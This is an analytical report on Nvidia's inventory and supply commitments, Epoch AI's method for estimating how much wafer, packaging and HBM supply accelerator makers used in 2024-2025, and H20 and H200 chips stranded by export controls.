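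The size of the inventory increase fits that explanation. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At a gross margin of 70 to 75%, those products cost Nvidia $5 billion to $6 billion to make, close to the $5.8 billion rise in inventory the quarter before. The match is partly coincidence, because some of the parts will have arrived before April or after July. Total revenue rose by $19.6 billion in Rubin's first quarter, so Rubin accounted for practically all of Nvidia's growth.

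The mix of Nvidia's inventory changed even more than the total. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026, DIGITIMES) reports that raw materials and work in process made up 78% of inventory in July 2026, up from 42% a year earlier. Multiplying the totals by these shares gives approximate dollar amounts and days held for each part.

| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
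| Raw materials and work in process | $6.3 billion (44 days) | $24.6 billion (93 days) |
| Finished goods | $8.7 billion (61 days) | $7.0 billion (26 days) |
| Total | $15.0 billion (106 days) | $31.6 billion (119 days) |

Nvidia's finished goods fell from two months of sales to less than four weeks. Its unfinished parts almost quadrupled, while its cost of revenue rose by only 87%. This is what one would expect if components were waiting for something, but the accounts combine dies and memory in one figure, so they do not show which was waiting. Hsiao interpreted the increase as memory that Nvidia had secured well ahead of Rubin. Relative costs support that view, because even a very large stock of dies would be worth only a few billion dollars. Wei's comment in July that packaging was holding back TSMC's customers is compatible with either explanation, since dies and memory both wait when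 packaging is short.

Higher prices explain part of the rise. Hsiao wrote that Nvidia was absorbing the cost of memory several quarters before its own price increases would take effect. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 also points to rising costs. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of 71 to 72%. After adjusting for the quarter's extra week, revenue per day would grow by about 4% and cost per day by about 18%. The shift to Rubin probably accounts for some of the gap, but Nvidia also said it was absorbing higher component costs to honor prices it had already agreed.

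A dollar of inventory in late 2026 therefore represented fewer parts than a dollar in 2025. The dollar value of inventory in July 2026 was 2.1 times its level a year earlier, a rise of 111%. If, for illustration, the average part had become 25% more expensive, the quantity would have risen by 69%. Any conversion into chips, such as Epoch AI's for 2024 and 2025, needs an estimate of what each component cost when Nvidia bought it.

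### Did the 2025 build signal weak demand?

In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's inventory grew by 32% and its revenue by 22%, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. Inventory rising faster than sales is usually interpreted as a possible sign of slowing demand or overproduction, according to OpenCapital. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) describes investors who worried at the time that AI was a bubble and that AI services would never earn enough to pay for the hardware.

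Nvidia said it needed the stock for future sales. On the results call that November, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors, "We are preparing for significant growth ahead." Nvidia had increased its supply commitments by 63% in the same quarter, which makes it unlikely that it was struggling to sell its existing stock, unless it had misjudged demand.

Later results favor Nvidia's explanation. Data-center revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and totaled $334 billion over the next four quarters, compared with $205 billion if it had stayed at the October level. In the first two of those quarters, the cost of revenue totaled $37.5 billion, nearly twice the October inventory, and the gross margin stayed at about 75%, which makes a large write-down of unsellable chips unlikely.

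Nvidia's inventory provisions, which cover expected losses on its stock, show no sign of trouble beyond the H20. According to Game Industry Library's summary, they were $378 million in the October 2025 quarter, up from $322 million a year earlier, but fell from 3.6% to 2.5% of cost of revenue. Provisions for the first nine months of the fiscal year rose from $876 million to $3.6 billion, mostly because of the H20 charge.

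Finished goods, the line where unsold chips would collect, were lower in July 2026 than in July 2025 although sales had roughly doubled, so the products were evidently selling. The one point in the sceptics' favor was that finished goods rose between January and October 2025, along with raw materials and work in process.

It is harder to establish whether those buyers could pay from their own resources. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July 2026, or 60 days of sales, up from 45 days a quarter earlier. Nvidia attributed the increase to longer payment terms on large agreements with certain investment-grade customers. It also said that many AI cloud companies and model makers were growing faster than their balance sheets could support, and it had begun to guarantee some of their data-center leases. Other agreements let Nvidia record a hardware sale to a cloud company immediately and share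 in the rental revenue later.

Nvidia was arguably supporting its own demand. This matters less for a count of accelerators than for investors, because a chip bought on credit still adds to national holdings when it arrives. It matters more for later years, when customers who cannot pay would stop ordering and parts would pile up.

### Supply commitments

A supply commitment is a promise to buy parts or to pay for production capacity. The parts may not exist yet, and they do not count as inventory until they arrive. Nvidia's commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed both increases mainly to memory. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) also reports the October rise, citing commentary by Nvidia's chief financial officer.

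| Due in | As of July 2026 ($ billion) | As of October 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | 92 | 69 |
| Fiscal 2028 | 87 | 203 |
| Fiscal 2029 | 88 | 92 |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | 12 | 26 |
| Total | 279 | 390 |

The July total was almost nine times Nvidia's inventory on the same day. The sum of the two is not a stockpile, because the July total includes memory that the memory makers will not produce until 2028.

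Most of the October increase falls in fiscal 2028, and Nvidia's commitments for that year are close to what it would need if its forecast is right. Its revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and its forecast for the fourth total about $424 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, to roughly $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72 to 73%. The cost of revenue would then be $200 billion to $208 billion, against commitments of $203 billion. If revenue grew half as fast at the same margin, the cost would be about $160 billion, and Nvidia would have committed to buy about $43 billion more than it needed for that year's sales.

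The near-term figure is harder to explain. Nvidia had $69 billion due in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, while its forecast implies a cost of revenue of about $37 billion for that quarter. If all the money is for parts and they arrive on time, inventory will rise by more than $30 billion in three months, roughly as much as Nvidia held in total in July 2026. But some deliveries may be late, and some of the money may be for capacity, on which Nvidia has been spending heavily. Hardwareluxx mentions an agreement worth nearly $3 billion with the chip packager Amkor and a multibillion-dollar investment in SPIL, another packager. The inventory figure for January 2027 should show how much of the $69 billion was for parts.

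Commitments also change within a quarter. Between July and October, the amount due in fiscal 2027 fell by $23 billion, while Nvidia's cost of revenue was $29 billion. Unless it ran down its inventory, Nvidia must have placed new orders for delivery before the end of January. The late-July schedule was therefore too low as a forecast of purchases over the following six months.

Libnanews points out that supply commitments are not customer orders and do not guarantee revenue. Nvidia can lose money on them if its forecast is wrong, since the H20 charge covered purchase obligations as well as chips already in stock. Commitments show what Nvidia expects to be able to sell and how much memory it has reserved, but they add nothing to an estimate of national accelerator holdings until suppliers deliver the parts and packaging companies assemble them.

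### TSMC and the memory makers

TSMC's inventory should contain the wafers that Nvidia's figures leave out, but the 87 days of inventory it reported for the second quarter of 2026 cover the whole company. That figure includes phone and PC processors as well as accelerators, at every stage from blank wafers to finished ones. Ramping up a new process, as TSMC did with 2-nanometer that quarter, can raise the figure even if AI production does not change. The figure can also fall while AI wafers accumulate, if wafers for other customers ship faster.

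The two companies' dollar figures are not directly comparable either, because TSMC values a wafer at what it cost to make, while Nvidia values it at the price it paid, which includes TSMC's profit. If TSMC's gross margin on a wafer were 60%, a wafer worth $8,000 on TSMC's books would be worth $20,000 on Nvidia's. The transfer would raise the companies' combined inventory by $12,000 without adding any dies, so many transfers in a short period can look like a build-up.

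SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also publish inventories without a separate line for HBM. Their totals include ordinary memory and flash storage, and Samsung's consolidated figure also includes phones and televisions. When memory is scarce, buyers draw down the makers' stocks of ordinary chips while HBM, which spends more than two quarters in production, accumulates as work in process. If ordinary memory fell by $1 billion and HBM in process rose by $700 million, the total would fall by $300 million even though more AI memory was on the way.

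When Nvidia takes delivery of HBM stacks before it can use them, the memory maker's inventory falls and Nvidia's raw materials rise, but the total stock of HBM doesn't change. A fall in SK Hynix's inventory could therefore mean either that the memory had gone into accelerators or that Nvidia was holding it unused.

Adding the companies' inventories together gives an inaccurate total because Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC close their books at the end of June and Nvidia closes its books in late July. A stack that SK Hynix shipped in mid-July would be in both SK Hynix's June inventory and Nvidia's July inventory. Nvidia's purchases in that quarter averaged about $330 million a day. If 60% of that was memory, the double count over the 26 days between the two dates could reach about $5 billion, roughly a fifth of Nvidia's raw materials and work in process. Using Nvidia's April figures instead would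 leave stacks that arrived in May and June out of both inventories.

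## Epoch AI's reconstruction of component use in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out a way to estimate, for 2024 and 2025, how many accelerators companies' inventories represent and when the wafers and memory went into them. Company accounts give the value of inventories on one day each quarter, but not these details. The method covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and three components: wafers from TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer processes, CoWoS packaging, and HBM.

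Epoch estimated the world's supply of each component and the four designers' use of it to find their share in each quarter. For wafer supply, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price, $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer and $17,500 for a 5-nanometer one, and then allowed for the roughly 10% of capacity outside TSMC. For packaging, it interpolated linearly between industry reports of TSMC's year-end capacity. For HBM, it divided a memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's estimated market share. SemiAnalysis's figures for 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 are 4 to 13% lower than Epoch's in every quarter, by Epoch's comparison, so Epoch may slightly overstate supply and understate the designers' share of it.

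Component use is harder to estimate. Epoch started with the number of accelerators sold, assigned their components to the earlier quarters in which the designers used them, and added the components in accelerators not yet sold.

### From the date of sale to the date of use

Epoch counts each component as used at the point its supply figure measures. TSMC earns wafer revenue when it ships finished wafers, so Epoch counts a die as used when its wafer is finished, about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold. Reported CoWoS capacity is the number of wafers the lines can process, so Epoch counts packaging as used when a chip enters the line, about 8 weeks before the sale. Epoch uses the same date for HBM because TSMC attaches the memory during packaging. The plausible ranges are 8 to 14 weeks before the sale for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for HBM.

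A quarter has 13 weeks. If sales are even through the quarter, only accelerators sold in its last three weeks contain dies that TSMC finished in the same quarter. The share of dies from the quarter before is therefore

lag ÷ 13 = 10 ÷ 13 ≈ 77%

and the other 23% fall in the quarter of sale. The same formula gives 62% for an eight-week lag, but Epoch uses a rounder two thirds, so that 67% of packaging and HBM use falls in the earlier quarter and 33% in the quarter of sale.

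Epoch AI's data for the fourth quarter of 2024 give Nvidia's sales of the H100 and H200 combined (the H200 has more memory), the H20, and the B200, the Blackwell model that came before the B300. As an example, the table applies the two splits to those sales, in thousands of accelerators.

| | Sold, Q4 2024 | Dies used in Q3 | Dies used in Q4 | Packaging and HBM used in Q3 | Packaging and HBM used in Q4 |
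|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 681 | 524 | 157 | 454 | 227 |
| H20 | 325 | 250 | 75 | 217 | 108 |
| B200 | 201 | 155 | 46 | 134 | 67 |
| Total | 1,208 | 929 | 279 | 805 | 403 |

Components used in a quarter go into accelerators sold in that quarter and the next. Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 and 681,000 in the fourth. Dies used in the third quarter were therefore 23% of 791,000 plus 77% of 681,000, or about 707,000. Third-quarter sales were 12% higher than die use because sales of these models were about to fall. When a product's sales are falling, estimating its output from inputs used in the same period gives too low a figure.

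None of this shows when the wafers were started. If they spent about another 13 weeks in the fab, 77% of the wafers for a quarter's sales would have started two quarters earlier and 23% one quarter earlier.

A ten-week lag from finished wafer to sale leaves little time for storage, because the steps from wafer test to final test already take 9 to 12 weeks. Nvidia's accounts suggest that finished accelerators wait longer before they are sold. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, of which Epoch attributes $2.45 billion to H200s waiting for Chinese buyers. The remaining $6.35 billion was about five weeks of sales at cost. If AI accelerators waited as long as the average Nvidia product, the lag was nearer 15 weeks, and all of the dies for a quarter's sales came from wafers finished in earlier quarters.

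A die bank would also lengthen the lag, depending on who holds it. SemiAnalysis noted that TSMC books no revenue on a banked wafer until it finishes the wafer, so the wafer also enters Epoch's supply figure late and the 10-week lag can still hold. If dies wait at Nvidia after TSMC has shipped them, the 10-week lag is too short, and Epoch would date their use too late.

### Turning inventory dollars into accelerators

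Sales figures exclude parts in accelerators that Nvidia had not yet sold, so Epoch estimated those from Nvidia's inventory. It attributed 70 to 80% of each inventory line to AI accelerators, based on their share of Nvidia's revenue, and divided the result by bill-of-materials cost.

That cost has four parts. The cost of each die is the wafer price divided by the number of working dies per wafer. The memory cost is the capacity in gigabytes times the price per gigabyte. The packaging cost is the price of a CoWoS wafer divided by the number of good packages it yields. The fourth part is the cost of the circuit board and power components. Epoch raises the die and memory costs slightly to account for parts lost in failed packages. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, within a range of $5,700 to $7,300, and sells for $33,000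 to $42,000. Dividing the value of inventory by price instead of cost would therefore give only about a sixth as many accelerators.

Finished goods convert directly into component counts because each contains the full set of parts, but work in process doesn't because it ranges from bare dies to nearly complete accelerators. Epoch assumed that 70% of work-in-process units had entered packaging, with a range of 55 to 82%. It reasoned that a die spends one to four weeks in test and dicing after Nvidia receives it, then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final test, so more than two thirds of the units should have entered packaging.

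Much depends on this figure. For example, suppose a B300 costs $7,800, the B200's cost plus 96 extra gigabytes of memory at $15 per gigabyte, and its two dies cost $1,000. Nvidia's work in process in January 2026 was $8.8 billion, and 75% of that is $6.6 billion.

| Assumed share that has entered packaging | Average cost per unit | Units in packaging | Units that are only dies | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
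| 70% | $5,760 | 802,000 | 344,000 | 1,146,000 |
| 50% | $4,400 | 750,000 | 750,000 | 1,500,000 |

Lowering the 70% figure to 50% barely changes the estimate of packaging and memory, because nearly complete units account for most of the money, but it raises the estimate of dies by almost a third. The 70% rests on Little's law, which gives the share of units in each stage only if parts move through without queueing. At these costs, a bank of dies for 500,000 accelerators would add only $500 million to work in process, and Epoch would count that as about 87,000 units, most of them in packaging.

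For raw materials, Epoch assumes that half of the accelerator-related amount is HBM (with a range of 30 to 70%) and dates it by purchase, assigning 30% of the January 2026 stock to the third quarter of 2025 and 70% to the fourth. Applied to Nvidia's $3.8 billion of raw materials, these assumptions assign about $1 billion of memory to the fourth quarter, or 9% of the HBM that Epoch estimates suppliers sold worldwide in that quarter. Epoch counts this memory as used even though it was still in storage, so its figures for HBM use overstate the number of accelerators that the memory had gone into.

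### Why the last quarter needs later data

Sales through December 2025 account for only a small part of the components that designers used in the fourth quarter. Epoch's lags assign to that quarter 77% of the dies and 67% of the packaging for accelerators sold in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the fourth quarter's use therefore can't be calculated without known or estimated sales from later quarters, and Epoch filled this gap differently for each company.

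Nvidia had not reported sales for the whole of the first quarter of 2026 when Epoch wrote its method, so Epoch used the late-January inventory as a stand-in. It assumed that Nvidia would sell its finished goods and most of its work in process within about a quarter. The dollar amounts are consistent with this, since the two categories totaled $17.6 billion and Nvidia's cost of revenue over the next three months was $20.5 billion. The assumption fails for the stranded H200s, which Epoch dated separately. Nvidia closes its books almost four weeks after the end of December, but Epoch assigned all of the work in process to the fourth quarter of 2025. It acknowledges that some of those parts entered production in January.

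AMD had already published its results for the first quarter of 2026, so Epoch could estimate that quarter's sales of Instinct, AMD's line of accelerators, and apply the normal lags. Those sales included most of the chips in AMD's work in process at the end of 2025, so Epoch left work in process out to avoid double counting. It adjusted separately for finished goods because AMD might have built accelerators that it still hadn't sold by the end of March. Unsold stock seemed plausible because demand for the MI325X was weak, export controls had blocked the MI308X that AMD designed for China, and accelerator revenue fell between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026.

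| AMD inventory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $0.35 billion | $0.91 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Work in process | $4.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Finished goods | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion |

AMD's finished goods doubled in 2025 while its work in process grew by only 11%, which is consistent with unsold products. But AMD also makes processors for PCs, game consoles and ordinary servers, and it doesn't disclose how much of its inventory is accelerators. Instinct accelerators brought in about 21% of AMD's revenue in 2025. Epoch assumed that accelerators made up 40% of inventory, because AMD had attributed the increase to data-center products, and used a range of 15 to 70%. With that range, the $2.5 billion of finished goods could contain between $375 million and $1.75 billion of accelerators.

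Epoch estimated that AMD completed about 20% of these accelerators in the third quarter of 2025, 35% in the fourth and 45% in the first quarter of 2026, and then applied the usual lags. It therefore assigned about 90% of the dies and 85% of the packaging to 2025, although the stock comes from a balance sheet dated March 2026. Epoch dated AMD's raw materials by when they were purchased, as it did Nvidia's, and assigned 30% of the March stock to the fourth quarter of 2025 and the rest to 2026.

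Epoch had no usable inventory figures for Google and Amazon because the companies' partners hold the unshipped chips, so it projected both companies' volumes for the first quarter of 2026. For Google, it used a forecast from Broadcom, the American chip company that organizes production of Google's TPUs. Broadcom expected $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue in its quarter to early May 2026. Epoch subtracted 40% for networking chips, assumed that 85% of the remaining $6.42 billion came from Google, and converted the resulting $5.46 billion into units and then into calendar quarters. This gave 441,000 TPUs, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000. The central figure looks reasonable against a later estimate on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which gives roughly 800,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2026 after growth of about 65%, implying some 485,000 in the second quarter.

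Epoch estimated that 210,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips shipped in the first quarter of 2025, followed by 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 in the next three quarters. It extended this trend to project 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026, give or take 30%. Dies used in the fourth quarter of 2025 then come to 23% of 335,000 plus 77% of 390,000, or 377,000. About 300,000 of those depend on the projection, so its 30% margin alone gives a range of 287,000 to 467,000.

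A sales projection counts the dies and packaging in chips about to ship but misses memory that the companies or their partners had bought further ahead. Epoch therefore expects its figures for Google and Amazon to be too low, especially for HBM.

### The shares Epoch found

By this method, the four designers used about 10% of the world's 3- and 5-nanometer wafers, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of HBM by value in 2025. In 2024 they used about 7% of the wafers and 66% of the HBM. Nvidia accounted for most of each 2025 figure.

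| Nvidia's share of supply | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| CoWoS packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | 45.6% | 69.3% |

The jump in HBM came largely from the B300, which carries more than three times as much memory as the original H100. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the HBM market doubled.

The quarterly figures are more useful for judging where stocks would form. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters. Their share of HBM rose from roughly 64–68% through 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. These shares suggest that packaging was the tightest step around the start of 2025, when dies would have waited for it, and that memory was the tightest in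 the second half of the year.

The fall from 99% to 83% does not reflect a drop in the amount of packaging. The table's quarterly capacity figures come from linear interpolation between the midpoints of the year-end reports.

| Quarter | CoWoS capacity (wafers) | Share used | Wafers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 104,000 | 98% | 102,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 125,000 | 99% | 123,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 149,000 | 83% | 124,000 |
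| Q3 2025 | 173,000 | 86% | 149,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 198,000 | 84% | 166,000 |

Use was flat between the first two quarters of 2025, so the whole drop in the share of capacity used comes from the assumption that TSMC added capacity at a steady pace. If the new lines opened late in the year, packaging stayed tight for longer than Epoch's figures suggest. The 14 to 17% left after subtracting the four designers' use isn't necessarily idle, because it includes other companies' chips and any errors in the estimates.

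### The shorter data insight

An earlier, shorter Epoch AI analysis of the same question gives somewhat different results, with about 12% of advanced logic and over 90% of both packaging and HBM. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* list dates it to March 12, 2026, and names Venkat Somala as the author, while the methodology relies on an AMD balance sheet from March 28. Epoch announced the full quarterly dataset on May 8 and last updated the file on July 23, according to its *Downloads* page.

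| | Data insight (March 2026) | Methodology (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Lag from logic wafer to sale | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Lag from packaging and HBM to sale | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| How Epoch applied the lag | Moved the supply window back | Moved each quarter's use back |
| Work in process that has entered packaging | 50% | 70% |
| Logic supply for 2025 | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | 3.8 million wafers |
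| CoWoS supply for 2025 | 580,000–625,000 wafers | About 645,000 wafers |
| HBM supply for 2025 | $31.6 billion | $35 billion |
| Share of logic | About 12% | About 10% |
| Share of packaging | Over 90% | About 87% |
| Share of HBM | Over 90% | About 90% |

In the data insight, Epoch compared a year's accelerators with component supply from an earlier 12-month window. With a 16-week lag, the logic for 2025 came from wafers of about September 2024 to August 2025, which Epoch approximated as a third of 2024's output plus two thirds of 2025's. With an 8-week lag, the window for packaging and memory was about November 2024 to November 2025. Supply was growing fast, so each window included less supply than calendar 2025.

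The lag treatment accounts for all of the difference in packaging. The newer estimate of 87% of 645,000 wafers is about 561,000, which is 93% of the middle of the older supply range and so consistent with "over 90%". For logic, the newer estimate of 10% of 3.8 million wafers is about 383,000. Applying the older page's formula to the newer supply figures gives 3.4 million wafers for its window, and 383,000 is 11.3% of that. The lag treatment therefore explains about 1.3 of the 2 percentage points, though this split is only approximate because the results are heavily rounded.

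Other inputs must explain the rest, including the assumption about work in process. In the B300 example, assuming 50% instead of 70% added 354,000 accelerators' worth of dies. At 15 to 25 accelerators per wafer, that is 14,000 to 24,000 wafers, or 0.4 to 0.7% of the older supply figure. The true effect is smaller because Epoch added only the year's increase in inventory in the older analysis, not the whole stock.

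Adding that increase may also have raised the older shares in another way. Given the 8-week lag, units in packaging in late January 2026 had entered it after the end of November, outside the supply window that Epoch compared them with. The estimate of use therefore includes growth in work in process, but the supply figure leaves out the matching capacity.

The estimates of Amazon's chips also differ. You and colleagues put Trainium2 shipments in 2025 at about 2 million, but the four quarterly figures in the methodology add up to 1.09 million. Epoch drew on its sales data for the March analysis, so it probably used the higher number. Amazon accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 87% share of packaging, and with the higher sales it would account for about 13. The choice of figure matters more than any of the lags, and Epoch doesn't explain the revision. You and colleagues estimated that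 two Amazon campuses built for the AI company Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in total by January 2026, but this doesn't settle which figure is right, because Amazon also shipped chips in 2024.

A ten-week lag matches the supply figure better than the older 16-week lag because it starts when TSMC ships the wafer and earns the revenue. On the same estimate, the wafer would still have been in the fab 16 weeks before the sale. But if accelerators spend five weeks in finished-goods inventory, the interval from finished wafer to sale is about 15 weeks, so the 16-week lag was closer, although the reasoning behind it was wrong.

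Epoch's documents give different values for the current logic lag. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the dataset gives 12 weeks, which would put 92% of dies in the quarter before the sale. It also describes work in process as dies that have not yet reached packaging, and gives slightly different totals. The FAQ is probably left over from an earlier version, since the methodology writes out the 10/13 split in full, though the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* lists only the initial release. The May announcement, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), gives about 11% of logic for 2024 and 2025, which doesn't match the methodology's 7% and 10%.

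### How far the estimates can be trusted

Epoch ran 10,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs, and it has more confidence in the annual totals than the quarterly ones. Its annual figures are close to those of other analysts. The bank JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch's 187,000, and that AMD used 52,000 in 2025, compared with Epoch's 55,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, at 96,000 for JP Morgan and 81,000 for Epoch, but JP Morgan counted everything that Broadcom ordered, which may include chips for other customers. TrendForce estimated Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, almost the same as Epoch's estimate. Agreement on annual totals is weak evidence that Epoch's dates are right, because a wrong lag would move parts between quarters and leave most of the annual total unchanged.

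Epoch describes two quarters as especially uncertain. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated packaging use was so close to capacity that use exceeded supply in many simulations, which is impossible. In the fourth quarter, the HBM figure depends heavily on the decision to assign most of Nvidia's year-end stock to those three months.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that Epoch's estimate for the fourth quarter is too high relative to the rest of the year. Nvidia's cost of revenue plus the rise in its inventory came to about $18.6 billion in the quarter to January 2026 and $74 billion over the fiscal year, including the H20 charge. If accelerators account for 70 to 80% of each total, Nvidia spent $13 billion to $15 billion on them in the quarter and $52 billion to $59 billion in the year. Epoch estimates that Nvidia used $13.4 billion of components in the fourth quarter. Its figures for the year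 imply roughly $38 billion, if Nvidia's share of the smaller items matches its share of wafers and packaging. Epoch's estimates should be lower than the figures from Nvidia's accounts, which also cover processors, cooling and staff. They are about 30% lower for the year but barely lower for the fourth quarter.

Companies don't publish some of the weakest inputs, such as the makeup of each inventory line and TSMC's packaging capacity. The sales figures are also estimates, which You et al. make by dividing revenue by assumed prices and then spreading Nvidia's fiscal quarters across calendar quarters. Their model gave 2.5 million Blackwell accelerators sold outside China by October 2025, while Jensen Huang's figure was 3 million. For the Hopper generation, it gave 4.3 million, compared with his 4 million. A 15% error in sales carries over directly to the estimates of wafers, packaging and memory.

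Epoch's component estimates also don't show how many chips are in use. They are based on counts of chips produced and sold, and You and colleagues note that these chips may not yet be running in a data center. The lags can be used to forecast sales about two months ahead from an estimate of packaging, provided that no large stock builds up between packaging and sale.

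## Finished H20 and H200 chips stranded by export controls

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower member of the Hopper generation, to comply with earlier export limits, and buyers elsewhere had little reason to choose it over an H100 or H200. The license requirement immediately left several hundred thousand finished H20s with few potential buyers. By the end of 2025 Nvidia also held about 700,000 unsold H200s, and in November 2026 some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland.

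The lags in Epoch AI's reconstruction assume that buyers take finished accelerators within weeks. The stranded H20 and H200 chips were finished, so counts of wafers, memory or packaging include them, but most did not go into data centers.

### The $4.5 billion charge

Epoch AI attributes $1.9 billion of Nvidia's $4.5 billion H20 charge to an inventory write-down. The remaining $2.6 billion would be for purchase obligations, if the charge contained nothing else.

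Only the $1.9 billion inventory part of the $4.5 billion can represent finished chips. Epoch divided the $1.9 billion by the H20's bill-of-materials cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 units, which implies a cost of $2,700 to $3,200 each. Dividing the full $4.5 billion by the same cost would give 1.4 million to 1.7 million chips.

Epoch cites independent reports that also put the number of H20s caught by the controls at 600,000 to 700,000 as support for its cost model. These reports give the model only limited support, because inventory can include loose dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips. If a fifth of the $1.9 billion was unfinished parts, the number of finished H20s would fall to 480,000 to 560,000.

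Nvidia could cancel its outstanding orders for a fee, or take the parts and use them in something else. It first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but the final charge was lower because, it said, it could reuse some materials. Some parts meant for H20s therefore probably went into other products.

### When Nvidia made the H20s

Epoch also estimated when Nvidia completed the stranded chips. The table below lists Epoch's estimated shares and the number of chips they imply for a total of 650,000. The last column moves the completion dates back two months, the approximate interval Epoch uses for these chips.

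| Month completed | Share | Chips | Dies finished and packaging started |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 9% | 60,000 | October 2024 |
| January 2025 | 15% | 100,000 | November 2024 |
| February 2025 | 23% | 150,000 | December 2024 |
| March 2025 | 31% | 200,000 | January 2025 |
| April 2025 | 22% | 140,000 | February 2025 |

By these figures, 47% of the components date from 2024, although Nvidia recorded the loss in April 2025. If the wafers spent about 13 weeks in the fab, TSMC started the last of them around November 2024, about five months before the license requirement. Nvidia could not have avoided the stock by cutting wafer orders when the rule changed.

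The monthly shares are assumptions. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold roughly 350,000 H20s in each of the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and reasons that it must have sold its older output and been left with the newest. But the shares also imply that Nvidia completed about 450,000 stranded H20s in the first quarter of 2025, on top of the 350,000 it sold, for a total of 800,000, about twice the figure for the quarter before.

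Nvidia could have doubled H20 output if it expected large Chinese orders, but it would have had to do so when packaging was scarcest. Assuming the H20s were made a few months earlier would not explain the stock much better, since packaging was almost as tight in late 2024. The stock may have been smaller than 650,000 chips, or Nvidia may have built it up over more than five months.

### Where the H20s went

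When a company sells stock it has already written down, it reverses that part of the loss. Nvidia reported a net release of $180 million in H20 charges for the quarter to July 2025, from selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. The release is 9.5% of the $1.9 billion write-down, or 57,000 to 66,000 chips on Epoch's numbers, at a price of $10,000 to $11,000 each. The release is consistent with the sales figure, since a cost of $180 million would give the sale a 72% margin, the same as Nvidia's overall margin that quarter.

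The US government began licensing H20 exports in August 2025, but Chinese buyers bought very few. Sales under the licenses totaled about $60 million. VectorShift, summarizing Nvidia's November 2025 results call, reports about $50 million in sales for the quarter to October and says sizable orders never materialized because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. At the price above, $60 million buys fewer than 6,000 chips, or under 1% of the stock.

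| | H20 chips (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Written down in April 2025 | 600,000–700,000 |
| Sold to a customer outside China | 57,000–66,000 |
| Sold to China under license | 6,000 |
| No public account | 540,000–630,000 |

Nvidia's later accounts, which bear on the last row, show no H20 release in the quarter to April 2026 and an insignificant one in the quarter to July. A bulk sale of written-down chips would probably have produced a visible release, so most of the H20s were probably still unsold by July, unless Nvidia sold them in the quarter to January 2026.

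It is not known whether Nvidia kept or scrapped the unsold chips, since neither would lead to a press release. Reworking them is less likely because packaging joins the dies and memory permanently, which makes the parts of a finished H20 much harder to reuse than loose ones. A late sale is also possible. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that in November 2026 US rules still allowed Nvidia to sell both H20s and H200s to vetted Chinese firms.

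### AMD's MI308X and what a write-down proves

AMD had a similar experience with the MI308X, its own accelerator for China, but with a better outcome. According to Epoch, AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X inventory in the second quarter of 2025. It reversed $360 million of this in the fourth quarter, after the US granted export licenses and AMD sold those units, leaving $440 million written off. If the reversal was proportional to the number of chips sold, AMD sold 45% of the written-down chips.

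AMD carried those chips at no value for about six months and then sold them, so the loss was only on paper. Estimating the number of chips in inventory by dividing its reported value by unit cost therefore misses written-down stock entirely. Nvidia's reported inventory of $11.3 billion in April 2025, for example, would have been about 17% higher if it had included the H20s at cost.

A write-down is weak evidence that the chips still exist years later, because the company may have scrapped them, and a charge for purchase obligations may cover parts that nobody ever made. A later sale is much better evidence. On that basis, AMD's reversal confirms a little under half of its batch, and Nvidia's release confirms about a tenth of its batch. An estimate of the world's stock of accelerators should probably include the remaining H20s, with their number as an upper limit.

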